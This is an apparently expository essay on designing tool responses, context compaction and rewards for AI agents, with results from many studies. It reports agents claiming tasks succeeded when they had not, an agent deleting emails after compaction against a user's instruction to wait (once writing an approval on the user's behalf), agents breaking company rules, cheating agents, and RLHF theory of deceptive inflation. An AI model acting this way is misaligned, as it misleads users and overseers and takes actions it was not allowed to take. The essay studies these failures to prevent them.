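Even an agent that learns by comparing its predictions with results needs a reliable account of those results, so someone has to expose the changes, at least in a test copy. Learning by experiment also means changing records to see what happens. Mishra and colleagues' agents took between 91 and 480 actions to do this, and few companies would allow that on live data. For a company that controls its own systems, it makes sense to expose changes first, because a change record includes the effects of rules that nobody has learned or written down. Learned or looked-up rules can then be used to preview an action that would be hard to reverse.

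The objections about price still hold, but mostly for raw logs. A single update to a support case in World of Workflows produced 88 entries, 78 of them newly created, even after Gupta and colleagues had filtered out tables that record only the platform's internal operations. A tool can filter further by returning the entries that concern people, assets and policies and keeping the rest available on request. Delay is harder to avoid when a workflow runs in the background, because the record may be incomplete when the tool returns it.

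Access rights need the most care because a change record can leak information. For instance, an automatic rule might copy a medical note into a field the agent is not allowed to read. The server should build the record with its own permissions, then remove what the agent is not allowed to see. It should also include a count of the entries it removed, so that the agent does not mistake a censored record for a complete one.

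Even a full log can have gaps. The log in Mishra and colleagues' system recorded which field had changed but not which rule had changed it, and it had no entries for newly created records.

### Failures that look like success

In the clearance example, every success message was true only in the narrow sense that the system had accepted the call. A worse case is a *silent failure*, in which the tool does not do its job but returns a result that looks normal.

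*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares silent tool failures with explicit ones. Agents answered questions about a simulated shop by chaining together lookups from a library of 1,665 tools. The researchers replaced some necessary tools with faulty ones. Some replacements returned an explicit error, others returned a wrong value with no error, and others did a similar-sounding but different job. At least one working route to the answer always remained. Every model in this comparison was least accurate when the replacements silently returned wrong values.

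In runs with several kinds of faulty tool, when a tool returned a wrong value without an error, agents passed that value on to a later call in 42.2% of cases (55.9% for GPT-5.4). After an explicit error, the rate was 0%, which is nearly guaranteed because an error message contains no value to pass on. Even then, some agents kept searching for tools that would use the output they had failed to get.

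One of the wrong values was a refund status of "tuna". A tool that checked its output against a list of permitted statuses would have returned an error. The same check would miss a status of "approved" for a refund the shop had refused, so a tool also needs to return where a value came from and when it was last updated.

An agent can turn a silent failure into a false report to its user. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls it a *false success* when an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. Of 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models, 1,730 failed, and 616 of those failures (about 6% of all runs) were false successes. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that the action must have worked rather than check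 whether it had.

False success accounted for nearly half of all failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. This fits the idea that an independent check of the state prevents false reports. But telecom was the only such setting, with 15 cases, and its tasks differ from the airline tasks in other ways.

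Better tool responses would not prevent every false success. In a second set of runs, on personal apps such as email and shopping, agents often read a great deal, changed nothing and then declared the task complete. The tools had given them no false information. The scaffold could catch some of these cases by rejecting "done" when the task requires a change and the agent has made none. Advani also found that language models were poor at detecting false success from transcripts, and recommends checking the system's state directly when the stakes are high.

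Agents often skip such checks even when they are available. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop, received a forged success message, and declared the job finished without opening the order to see whether the return existed. Four of the six text-based agents in that study declared completion in at least 99% of the runs where the researchers had interfered, though 54–85% of those runs had failed. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a test of agents that work across several devices, found that agents frequently confirmed that a file existed or a command had returned successfully, but not that the contents were right.

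A single "success" field makes this mistake easy because it merges three facts: the system accepted the request, the change took place, and the result is what the user wanted. A tool can establish the first two by rereading the record after writing to it, but only someone who knows the task can judge the third.

### Responses written for language models

The idea that a program's output should suit a language model is older than these studies. *SWE-agent* (2024) introduced a coding agent from Princeton and argued that its *agent-computer interface*, the commands it can give and the format of what comes back, has a large effect on its performance. Princeton NLP's *Agent Computer Interface (ACI)* describes what the team settled on after comparing designs:

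| Job | Ordinary command line | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Prints the whole file | Shows 100 lines at a time, with commands to scroll and search |
| Search a folder | Can print every matching line | Lists only the files that contain a match |
| Edit code | Accepts any edit | Rejects an edit that leaves the code syntactically wrong |
| Run a command that prints nothing | Returns nothing | Returns a message that the command succeeded without output |

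The last message is "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output." It removes an ambiguity, because an empty response could also mean that the command had hung or that the scaffold had lost the output. But it is not enough for a deletion, because the agent would see the same message after a command followed a link and erased a live database. A message such as "Deleted 214 files, 180 of them outside the folder you named" would at least let the agent stop before the next folder.

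The syntax check is the stronger design because it prevents the faulty edit instead of describing it afterwards. Returning more information does not always help, and when the Princeton team added context around each match in the search tool's results, the model became confused. That finding weakens the case for change records. Later models can handle far more text, but even in World of Workflows, longer records were associated with poorer detection of violations. A good response therefore puts a short summary first and makes the details available through a further call.

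*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) goes further, treating interfaces like SWE-agent's as a transitional stage and arguing that companies should redesign the software itself for use by machines. Change records are a good argument for that view, because a layer around an old system can shorten or reword what the system returns, but it cannot report the fall in X's clearance unless the system makes that change available somewhere.

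### A specification for a response

A good response covers four things: what changed, what did not, what is unknown, and how to undo it. If the tool that assigned device D had followed this pattern, its response might have looked like this:

```
RESULT: request accepted, but D is NOT assigned to X.

CHANGED
  D (asset 8841)  assigned_to   none -> X      your request
  X (user 2207)   clearance     3 -> 2         automatic rule
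  D (asset 8841)  assigned_to   X -> none      automatic rule

CHECKED AND UNCHANGED
  X still has assets 5120, 5121 and 5122.

UNKNOWN
  1 background workflow is still running. Call get_changes(op_771).
  2 further changes are in records you may not read.

UNDO
  restore(op_771) returns X to clearance 3. Needs an administrator.
  Unassigning D will not restore the clearance.
```

The result comes first and describes the final state of the record. If the tool had just repeated the agent's request, the result would have been "D assigned to X", which was true for less than a second. Putting the result on one line also helps if the scaffold later shortens old responses.

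Each entry under "changed" gives the old value, the new value and a cause, so that the agent can separate its own edits from the system's. If the log does not identify the rule behind a change, the entry can read "not part of your request". The identifiers beside the names prevent a common mistake. When Gupta and colleagues asked models to reconstruct tool calls, 73.5% of the errors in the user field came from giving a username where the system needed an internal identifier.

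No response can list everything that stayed the same, so it should list the effects that the agent expected or the preview showed but that did not occur, and the facts that the relevant policies depend on. Gao and colleagues point out that a field missing from a response may still have changed, so the agent needs to know which fields the tool checked. An entry such as "line total: not recalculated" would have shown Mishra and colleagues' agents that the total had not been updated. That might not have been enough, since those agents also kept an old rule after reading lists of active rules that did not include it. The scaffold should therefore store the agent's prediction and add any mismatch with the result to the context.

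As in the trash preview, a tool that cannot check something should return "unknown" and not an empty list, which an agent will probably read as "none". The tool should also report the outcome as unknown when a call times out. A payment that timed out may or may not have gone through, and an agent that treats the timeout as a failure may pay twice. The response should include a way to find out, such as an operation number the agent can look up.

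Running the opposite command often doesn't undo an action. Taking D away from X leaves X at clearance 2, because there is a workflow that lowers clearance but none that raises it. Restoring the old value can also trigger other workflows, so the tool has to reverse the whole operation or state which parts will remain. The response should also give any deadline for undoing the action, such as the day the trash empties. If the action can't be undone, as with a sent email, the tool should already have disclosed that in the preview.

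## Keeping rules and facts in view over a long task

A good tool response helps an agent only while it stays in the agent's context. A long task can produce several times more text than fits in the model's context window, so a rule or fact the agent received early can be lost before the agent takes the action that depends on it.

### How the scaffold makes room

One method is to clear old tool responses. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a service that by default starts clearing when the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. It replaces responses with placeholders, oldest first, but keeps the latest three responses and all of the agent's own calls. If the storage agent looked up a link's target early in a job and has made many calls since, its context would show the request but not the answer. Developers can exempt chosen tools from clearing.

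The other common method is compaction, which replaces older context with a summary:

1. After each model response, the scaffold compares the number of tokens with a threshold.
2. If the total is too high, the scaffold asks the model, or a cheaper one, to summarise the work so far.
3. The scaffold replaces the history with the summary.
4. The agent continues from the summary as if it were the original conversation.

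In Anthropic's example, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to 2,000 or 3,000.

The scaffold often keeps the full transcript on disk but rarely rereads it. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Context Compaction Theory* that using Claude Fable 5 to read 800,000 tokens of history and write a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. The scaffold would have to repeat this for every query, so scaffolds instead build each new summary from the previous one. A fact left out of one summary will be missing from later ones unless the agent looks it up again or someone repeats it.

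A summariser also has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items, with instructions that the summary would be used only to check whether an item was on the list. Answers based on the summary were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such checks, did far better in the same space. An agent that needs an exact list, such as the folders it has already checked, should keep it in a file or database. Anthropic also advises against relying on compaction for precise recall of early details.

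### An instruction to wait

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how compaction affects a user's instruction. The researchers gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and had a delete tool with no approval step. A scripted user told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion. The scaffold compacted the context once, at 100,000 tokens.

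The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The researchers produced these 100 sessions from only 20 summaries, continuing each one with five differently worded prompts. Five of the summaries still contained the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing and in 2 of the 25 where it remained.

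When the researchers restated the lost instruction after the same summaries, violations fell by more than half, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it wrote an approval on the user's behalf and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

### Nine rules and seven models

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested nine rules on seven models. In each scenario, the agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then worked through harmless tasks. At the end, it received a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked the resulting tool call, for instance by reading the recipient's address.

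No model broke a rule that was still in view. After one compaction, models broke the rule in 30% of runs, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models that never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so on average compaction undid nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect.

The missing rules explain the violations better than the length of the conversation does. Across a wider set of compacted runs, the violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it did not. Chen also tested GLM-5.1 with edited summaries. The model broke the rules in 60% of runs when the summary omitted them, and in none when Chen put them back into the same summary.

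Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms. The increase was 62 points for the ban on external email and 43 for a $100 spending limit, but zero for the ban on revealing a customer's social security number. Models learn in training to refuse many plainly dangerous requests, so they don't need a written reminder to do so, but training doesn't teach them that Maria must agree before anyone deletes her files. A safety test made up of well-known dangerous requests would therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

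In another test, one model wrote the summary and a second model acted on it. The table shows how often the second model broke a company rule, with 15 runs per cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The choice of summariser affected the violation rate more than the choice of agent. Averaged over the acting models, the rate ranged from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. It ranged from 29% with Claude as the agent to 55% with DeepSeek, averaged over the summarisers. A company that switches to a cheaper summariser may therefore make its agent less safe, even if it keeps the same acting model.

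Chen asked for very short summaries, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. When the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

### Longer tasks and real users

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied tasks that take hours. In one, ProgramBench, an agent has to recreate an existing program from a working copy and its documentation. The first message contains three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the scaffold's request for a summary mentioned constraints that should persist.

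GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. This difference probably explains part of the rise between the first summary and the tenth. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run and the other two models 15 to 28 times, so the later averages come mostly from the models that omit more rules.

The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 lasting instructions. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It omitted 6% of the specifications of what to build, but about 36% each of the instructions on how to work and on what not to touch. An agent can recover much of a specification by rereading the code it has written, whereas an instruction to leave the billing folder alone may exist only in the conversation.

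These losses were hard to detect from task scores. For the two models with windows of about a million tokens, scores were nearly the same whether the scaffold compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. With early compaction, the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on one benchmark. A team that chose its compaction settings by task score could easily choose ones that make the agent lose rules.

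Salle and colleagues did not show that the missing rules led to misconduct. The agents that cheated on ProgramBench started before the first compaction, so a rule lost in compaction cannot explain why they began. The evidence that such losses change agents' behavior comes from the simpler experiments with the mailbox and the company rules.

Wang and colleagues ran a second set of tests, mostly on smaller open-weight models, in which they inserted instructions into long and often unrelated histories. Summaries kept only 17% of the instructions on average. The 81% from real sessions is probably a better guide to coding work with a strong model. Users can improve retention a little. With the best summariser in one set of tests, adding the words "This is an important constraint" raised it from 24% to 38%. Repeating an instruction also helped, but most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions.

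### Prohibitions that fade in plain view

A larger context window postpones compaction, but a model can become less reliable at following a rule even while the rule's text remains in context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models debug a simulated web application. Early on, each model read a file with eight formatting rules. Some required an action, such as including the incident number in every reply, and others prohibited one, such as using bullet points.

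Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, yet it included the required incident number every time. Two of the other three models with detailed results showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule. Repeating the rules before the point where compliance had collapsed restored it. A company that only checks each reply for a required phrase would miss the broken prohibitions.

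Breaking a rule about bullet points harms no one, and Gamage did not test whether a ban on revealing passwords fades as quickly. But the result limits what we can conclude from the perfect compliance in Chen's experiment, because Chen tested the effect of length with a history of only 5,900 tokens, while Gamage's conversations reached about 35,000.

### Summaries that hide a mistake

A summary also has to describe what the agent has done, including its errors, even though they take up space and may mislead the model. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of leaving errors out, using agents that filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. They froze 319 runs after the agent had stored a wrong value, then edited the history and let another model continue. The table shows how many entries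 the second model got right among the next few that needed filling or correcting.

| History given to the second model | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Error left in, with a note giving the correct value | 66% |
| Error left in, with a note containing no information | 51% |
| Error left in, no note | 50% |
| Error rewritten as if the agent had stored the correct value | 44% |

The last version contained the right answer but made the entry look finished. The plan still held the wrong value, and the second model had less reason to go back and correct it.

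In another experiment, the researchers changed the message that followed a database write. When the write had failed, agents completed 28% of tasks after a false success message, compared with 45% after a true failure message. When the write had succeeded, they completed 38% after a false failure message, compared with 49% after a true success message. If the successful write had added a new record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message.

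Pakhomov and colleagues edited the histories by hand rather than testing a working compaction system. Their helpful note supplied the correct value, which a summariser may not know. Even so, a summary should keep unresolved errors and the current state of the records. In the earlier example of the two devices, the agent could plan its next step correctly from "Assigned D to X, but an automatic rule took D back and lowered X's clearance to 2", whereas "Assigned D to X" alone would be a harmful summary.

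### Ways to keep a rule in force

| Remedy | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the rules after each summary | Rules that can be quoted | Someone has to identify them, and the model may still disregard them |
| Put the rules in the system message | Rules known before the task starts | Misses instructions given during the task |
| Keep the rules in files | Standing rules for a project | Some files load only when the agent opens related ones |
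| Have the agent take notes on disk | Findings and progress | The agent has to save the right things and read them again |
| Enforce the rules in code | Rules a program can check | Cannot judge vague or unforeseen cases |

Repeating the rules was the most effective method relative to the tokens it used. Chen had the scaffold store each rule separately and insert it word for word after every compaction, a method called pinning. In the main test, pinning added about 47 tokens per compaction and reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. It did not make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was just left in the uncompacted history.

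Pinning a rule depends on recognising it first. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read every user message and add lasting instructions to a register. The scaffold attached this register, which contained 90–95% of the instructions, to each summary. Models then chose the compliant answer in 93–96% of test questions. But the small model looked for rules only in the user's messages, so it would miss a policy in a document the agent had opened. It also never removed entries, so a rule the user had withdrawn could stay in force.

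The system message, the standing instructions that the scaffold sends with every model call, usually sits outside the history that compaction replaces. Chen found no rise in violations when company rules were in the system message, but a rise of 50 points when the same rules were in a user message, 45 in a memory entry and 33 in a tool response. A company should therefore put its permanent rules in the system message, but an instruction such as "wait until I've checked with Maria" may come up only halfway through a job.

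Rules kept in files can survive any number of summaries if the scaffold reloads them. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent rereads the project's main instruction file after each compaction. Rules for a particular subfolder are less secure because they enter the context when the agent reads or edits a matching file, and Anthropic warns that compaction then summarises them with everything else. An agent that deletes the subfolder with a shell command may not open any file in it, so the rule protecting that folder could be missing from the context. Anthropic recommends moving any rule that must persist into the main file.

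Notes are more useful for findings than for rules. *Compaction*, the documentation for a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a default setting that warns a model with a memory tool to save important content before compaction. But when Salle and colleagues saved the whole history to a file and included the file's location in the summary, no model did measurably better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

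Facts need different treatment from rules because they change without anyone telling the agent. If the scaffold pinned "X has clearance 3", the agent would keep receiving that line after the value in the database changed to 2. It is safer to pin the record's identifier and the reason it matters, then read the current value just before acting. The trash tool described earlier forces the agent to make this check.

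The surest protection for irreversible actions is a check outside the model. Claude Code supports hooks, which are programs that run at set points in a session and, as Anthropic notes, do not depend on the context. In the mailbox experiment, a delete tool that required a recorded approval from the user would have blocked every deletion, including those in the 13 sessions where the agent had just received the instruction again. This kind of check can verify an approval or a recipient's address, but it cannot determine whether an email is "obviously outdated". When it blocks a call, its error message should quote the rule to put it back in the agent's context.

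## What the training signal and the evaluator can see

Restoring a rule to an agent's context helps with one task. Training changes how the agent behaves in every later task, but it can discourage a harm only if the harm affects the reward. The reward often depends on different information than the agent receives, and the people who judge the agent may have information that differs from both.

### Three viewpoints

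Suppose a company trains its storage agent on a copy of its files. The agent receives a listing with names, dates and link flags. A program calculates the reward from the gigabytes freed. Later, a manager judges the agent's work by reading its final message. The company has chosen separately what information the agent, the reward program and the manager receive, and only the agent receives the link flags.

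In some set-ups, the training signal depends on what human evaluators can see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of an agent's behaviour and a program learns a reward from their choices, so the reward omits facts those people lacked. The reward can also depend on information the agent cannot observe. A simulator holds the complete state, so a trainer can penalise the loss of a file that the agent could not detect.

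Many evaluators are now language models. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) lists what its judge of web agents receives: the task, each action with its web address and the agent's reasoning, a text version of the final page, and the first and last screenshots. The judge has to consider side effects before it decides whether the task succeeded, but the list includes no record of changes to the website's database.

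Outsiders often cannot check what a reward measured. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), developers of research agents typically release the trained policy and its training data, but not a runnable version of the reward.

### What training can teach

The table uses the storage agent again. The deciding fact is whether an item is a link, and the harm is the loss of live files.

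| Does the agent observe the fact? | Does the reward measure the harm? | What training can teach | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | To avoid the harm selectively | Deletes folders and leaves links alone |
| Yes | No | Nothing about the harm | Deletes both, because both count as progress |
| No | Yes | One policy for all the look-alike cases, or to check first | Deletes both, deletes neither, or looks up the target |
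| No | No | Nothing about the harm | Deletes both, with excellent training results |

An agent may ignore a fact it can observe if its reward doesn't depend on that fact. *RLVP* (2026) used small artificial tasks with rules such as "read before you change anything" and "do not repeat a request that was just refused". Breaking these rules did not affect the final result. Agents rewarded only for the result learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Agents that were also penalized for violations almost never broke the rules and still solved most tasks. Because the rules concern the agent's own recent steps, the agents trained without the penalty probably had the information they needed to follow the rules but no incentive to do so.

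The opposite gap occurs when the reward measures a harm but the agent lacks the information it needs to avoid it. One example was the box-pushing robot that was penalized for soiling rugs but had no input for rugs. Language models can have the same problem when they lack labels describing each tool's effects. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), models learned to ask for confirmation before risky calls. Those that never received the labels learned to rely on the tools' names instead, and lost much of the habit when given unfamiliar tools. One of the training recipes therefore includes the labels in the tool descriptions.

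An agent that lacks a fact can also learn to ask for it. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a proof about an assistant whose requests are sometimes ambiguous. If the assistant never asks questions, its expected number of errors grows in proportion to the number of ambiguous requests, however long it learns. If it asks k well-chosen questions with m possible answers each, its chance of error on an ambiguous request is at most 1/mᵏ. With three yes-or-no questions for each of 100 ambiguous requests, the assistant asks 300 questions and makes at most 12.5 errors in expectation. The proof assumes that each question divides the remaining possibilities evenly, and such questions may be hard to write for a company's file server.

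When the agent observes the relevant fact and the reward measures the harm, the agent can learn to avoid that harm selectively, but it may not. The island-crossing agent described earlier observed all the water and was penalized for entering it, but without an extra input it learned to hover near the start.

### Rewards based on what the agent sees

A designer might try to close the gap by calculating the reward from the agent's own observations. In a 2019 post, *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner explains why this may fail. Even a wise and patient person who examined each image from an agent's camera could not score it properly, because different situations can produce the same image. A black image might mean that the lights are off or that something terrible has happened in the dark.

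If a harmless state and a harmful one produce the same observation, a reward based on that observation is the same in both. An agent that plans ahead then has no reason to prefer the harmless state, and it has a reason to prefer the harmful one if the harmful route produces high-scoring observations sooner.

Whether such a reward works therefore depends on what the agent can do. A summary in the comments on Turner's post gives the example of an agent that should gather the blue blocks in a room and earns reward for having blue in view. This reward might work well if the agent can only pick up and move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint. A team that adds a tool to a trained agent should review the reward before training the agent further.

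Turner's claim concerns a farsighted agent that can find the best policy, and a reward that scores one observation at a time or a short run of them. Richer observations probably ease the problem. In a fully observable world, some reward of this kind makes only desirable policies optimal, at least if the world is deterministic and has finitely many states, though a designer still has to find that reward. The argument does not apply to methods that score whole sequences of observations, as some forms of RLHF do, because a sequence can show whether the agent carried blocks or painted the wall.

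### Feedback from a partial view

Scoring whole sequences does not help if the evaluator's view of them is incomplete. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF then rewards. In their model the agent observes the full state, while the evaluator receives only some observations and forms a belief about what happened. Let G be the true value of a run and G_obs the value the evaluator expects from those observations. The evaluator prefers run A to run B with probability

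1 / (1 + exp(−β(G_obs(A) − G_obs(B)))),

where β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the run that seems better. With β = 1 and a difference of 2, that happens 88% of the time. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats G_obs as if it were G and trains the agent to maximise it.

The main theorem compares the policy that is best by G_obs with the one that is truly best, in cases where neither is best by both measures. It assumes that each state always produces the same observation. The reasoning is short:

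1. For any policy, average apparent value equals average true value plus the evaluator's average overestimate, minus the average underestimate.
2. The trained policy has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy, but a lower true value.
3. So either the overestimate has grown or the underestimate has shrunk, or both.

Lang and colleagues call a larger overestimate *deceptive inflation*. The definition depends only on these averages, so the agent need not intend to deceive. They call a smaller underestimate *overjustification* when the agent reduces true value to achieve it. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, which leaves the adviser better informed but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

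The theorem describes the behaviour that perfect training on unlimited feedback would favour, not how often real agents behave this way. The gap would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects, but no evaluator can do this in practice.

A training program could correct for the evaluator's partial view if it knew what the evaluator believed after each set of observations. Lang and colleagues tried this in four tiny simulated cases. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them and the corrected version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Even with the correction, different values can produce exactly the same feedback. If an evaluator never believes that a live file was lost, the program cannot learn from any number of ratings how much that evaluator would mind losing one.

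Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, made the correction more realistic. People do not assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer system, so the new model describes their beliefs using a few features, such as "freed space" or "kept a backup". The program credits a rating to the features that the evaluator believed were present, whether or not they were. Lang and Forré also show that the belief model need not be exact, as long as it is flexible enough to represent the true one. They suggest building it from a large pretrained model but have not tested this.

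Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, studied a related question, whether developers could ask an agent about facts they cannot observe. In their example, developers train an agent to answer questions about the weather. They have measurements of temperature, rain and wind but not of sunshine, so they can base the reward for an answer about sunshine only on their best guess.

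Friedl and colleagues prove that even if every judgement during training is correct, training may produce an agent that gives the answers its evaluator would accept instead of the answers it believes. This can happen whenever the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the training method has no preference among equally capable agents. If the evaluator's errors during training follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent ends up this way. The first result covers only methods that judge behaviour, so methods that inspect the agent's internal workings might avoid the problem.

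### Better views and better judges

An evaluator can judge the same step very differently when it sees more of the run. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a language model scored and ranked the steps an agent had taken in a run. When it also saw the observation that followed each step, the steps moved by an average of 1.95 places in its ranking, and when it saw the whole run, they moved by 3.30. In a task that involved heating a mug, its score for opening the microwave rose from 0.20 to 0.76 when it could see the whole run. Similarly, a harmful deletion could look reasonable until the evaluator sees a later step fail because the file is missing.

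Giving an evaluator more information is not always enough. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 runs by web agents for success, side effects and repetition, then compared language-model judges with the experts. For side effects, they published results for a judge based on GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model. Only about 7% of the runs it flagged had a side effect according to the experts. It caught 76% of the side effects when it received neither the final page nor a screenshot, but only 32% when it received both. The experts themselves worked mainly from screenshots, so they may have missed automatic changes elsewhere in the system.

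Training can also correct for an evaluator's known error rates. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes agents trained on the verdicts of a model that judges screenshots. When each operating system had its own agent, the correction raised the three reported scores from 0.149 to 0.203, from 0.357 to 0.442 and from 0.418 to 0.432. But a correction based on overall error rates cannot recover a fact that no screenshot contains, because two runs that look the same to the evaluator receive the same verdict and therefore the same corrected reward.

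For harms of that kind, the reward has to use a different source of information. The change records that helped agents in World of Workflows could also go to the program that calculates the reward and to the people who review the run. Full inspection takes a lot of work, but Lang and colleagues point out that a company can combine a few fully informed judgements with many less thorough ones. *CUARewardBench* (2025) tests reward models for agents that operate computers. Its human annotators considered harmful changes to the computer's final state when they judged success, even though a script could already score the tasks.

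### Learning a penalty for side effects

If people can recognise a harm when it happens, an agent can learn a penalty for it from their feedback. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) starts with an agent that already does its job well but has no information about side effects. The agent collects feedback on its actions, trains a model to predict the penalty for each action in each state, and then plans again with that penalty included.

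The new plan prioritizes the task over avoiding side effects. A number called the *slack* sets how much expected task reward the agent may give up to reduce harm. To find the smallest slack that avoids all harm, a program calculates the best achievable task reward, removes every harmful action, calculates it again, and takes the difference. For the robot that can cross a rug in 4 steps or go around it in 6, that slack is 2. If no harmless route exists, the program returns infinity and the user has to choose a limit.

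This calculation doesn't consider whether the last reduction in harm justifies the extra slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs a slack of 50% to avoid all harm but could reduce the expected penalty to 3 with a slack of 25%. The program would still set the slack at 50%.

The researchers compared several kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What the agent learns from | Main weakness |
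|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | People can rarely give exact penalties |
| Strict approval | A person rejects every harmful action | Mild and severe harms look the same |
| Lenient approval | A person rejects only severely harmful actions | The agent never learns about mild harms |
| Corrections | A person watches and replaces bad actions | Someone has to watch constantly |
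| Demonstrations | Differences between the agent's actions and a person's | Harmless differences count as harmful, and unvisited states give no information |
| Exploration | Penalties the agent receives while trying actions | Can be unsafe outside a simulator |

The feedback methods were tested in two simulated domains, with five 15-by-15 grids for each. In one, a robot pushed a box over surfaces that it could damage. In the other, a car could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. Mild harms carried a penalty of 5 and severe ones 10. Corrections needed the fewest examples. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the harm after 500 queries. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more did not always reduce the harm further. The slack needed to avoid all harm was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task.

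When harm was unavoidable, strict approval did worse, because an agent that has learned only to distinguish harmful from harmless cannot choose the lesser harm. The researchers also tried a general penalty for changing the environment, like the impact penalties described earlier. This penalty performed poorly with a learned model of the side effects, but with a perfect model it sometimes came close to the best possible result.

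*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a later method that chooses both where to ask for feedback and what kind to request. It groups similar states, asks most often in the groups where the agent's predictions have been most wrong, and weighs how informative each kind of feedback is against the effort it requires. In four simulated domains, the method reduced harm at least as much as the alternatives did. Compared with an agent that ignored side effects, it raised the average cost of finishing the task from 36.1 to 49.2 in a navigation domain and from 36.0 to 63.0 in a room with vases. Anand and Saisubramanian describe the effect on performance as not substantial, but the 75% increase in the vase room would matter to most users.

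Both methods depend on a state with enough information to predict the harm. The box-pushing robot had an input for the type of surface, and the car had inputs for puddles and pedestrians. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed these inputs, the agents became worse at avoiding harm with every kind of feedback. Without the surface input, a person might reject a push across a rug and approve one across bare floor, but the robot would record conflicting verdicts on the same action in the same state.

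### When the state lacks the deciding fact

In an older line of work, the agent still lacks the fact but learns when to ask for help. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) considers a car trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the car has no input that distinguishes an ambulance from other traffic. The paper calls a state a *blind spot* if the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent. A single report of an unacceptable action proves a blind spot, but even many reports of acceptable actions don't rule one out, since an ambulance may not have come by yet.

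A program learned from a limited number of such reports to predict which states were blind spots. The agent then asked for help in those states and otherwise followed its old policy. In a version of the game Flappy Bird with a hidden hazard, an agent that never asked scored −316 and one that always asked scored 13. An agent trained on a lenient teacher's corrections asked 14% of the time and scored −125. An agent trained on one kind of demonstration asked 5% of the time and scored −373, worse than never asking, because the demonstrations had missed the dangerous states.

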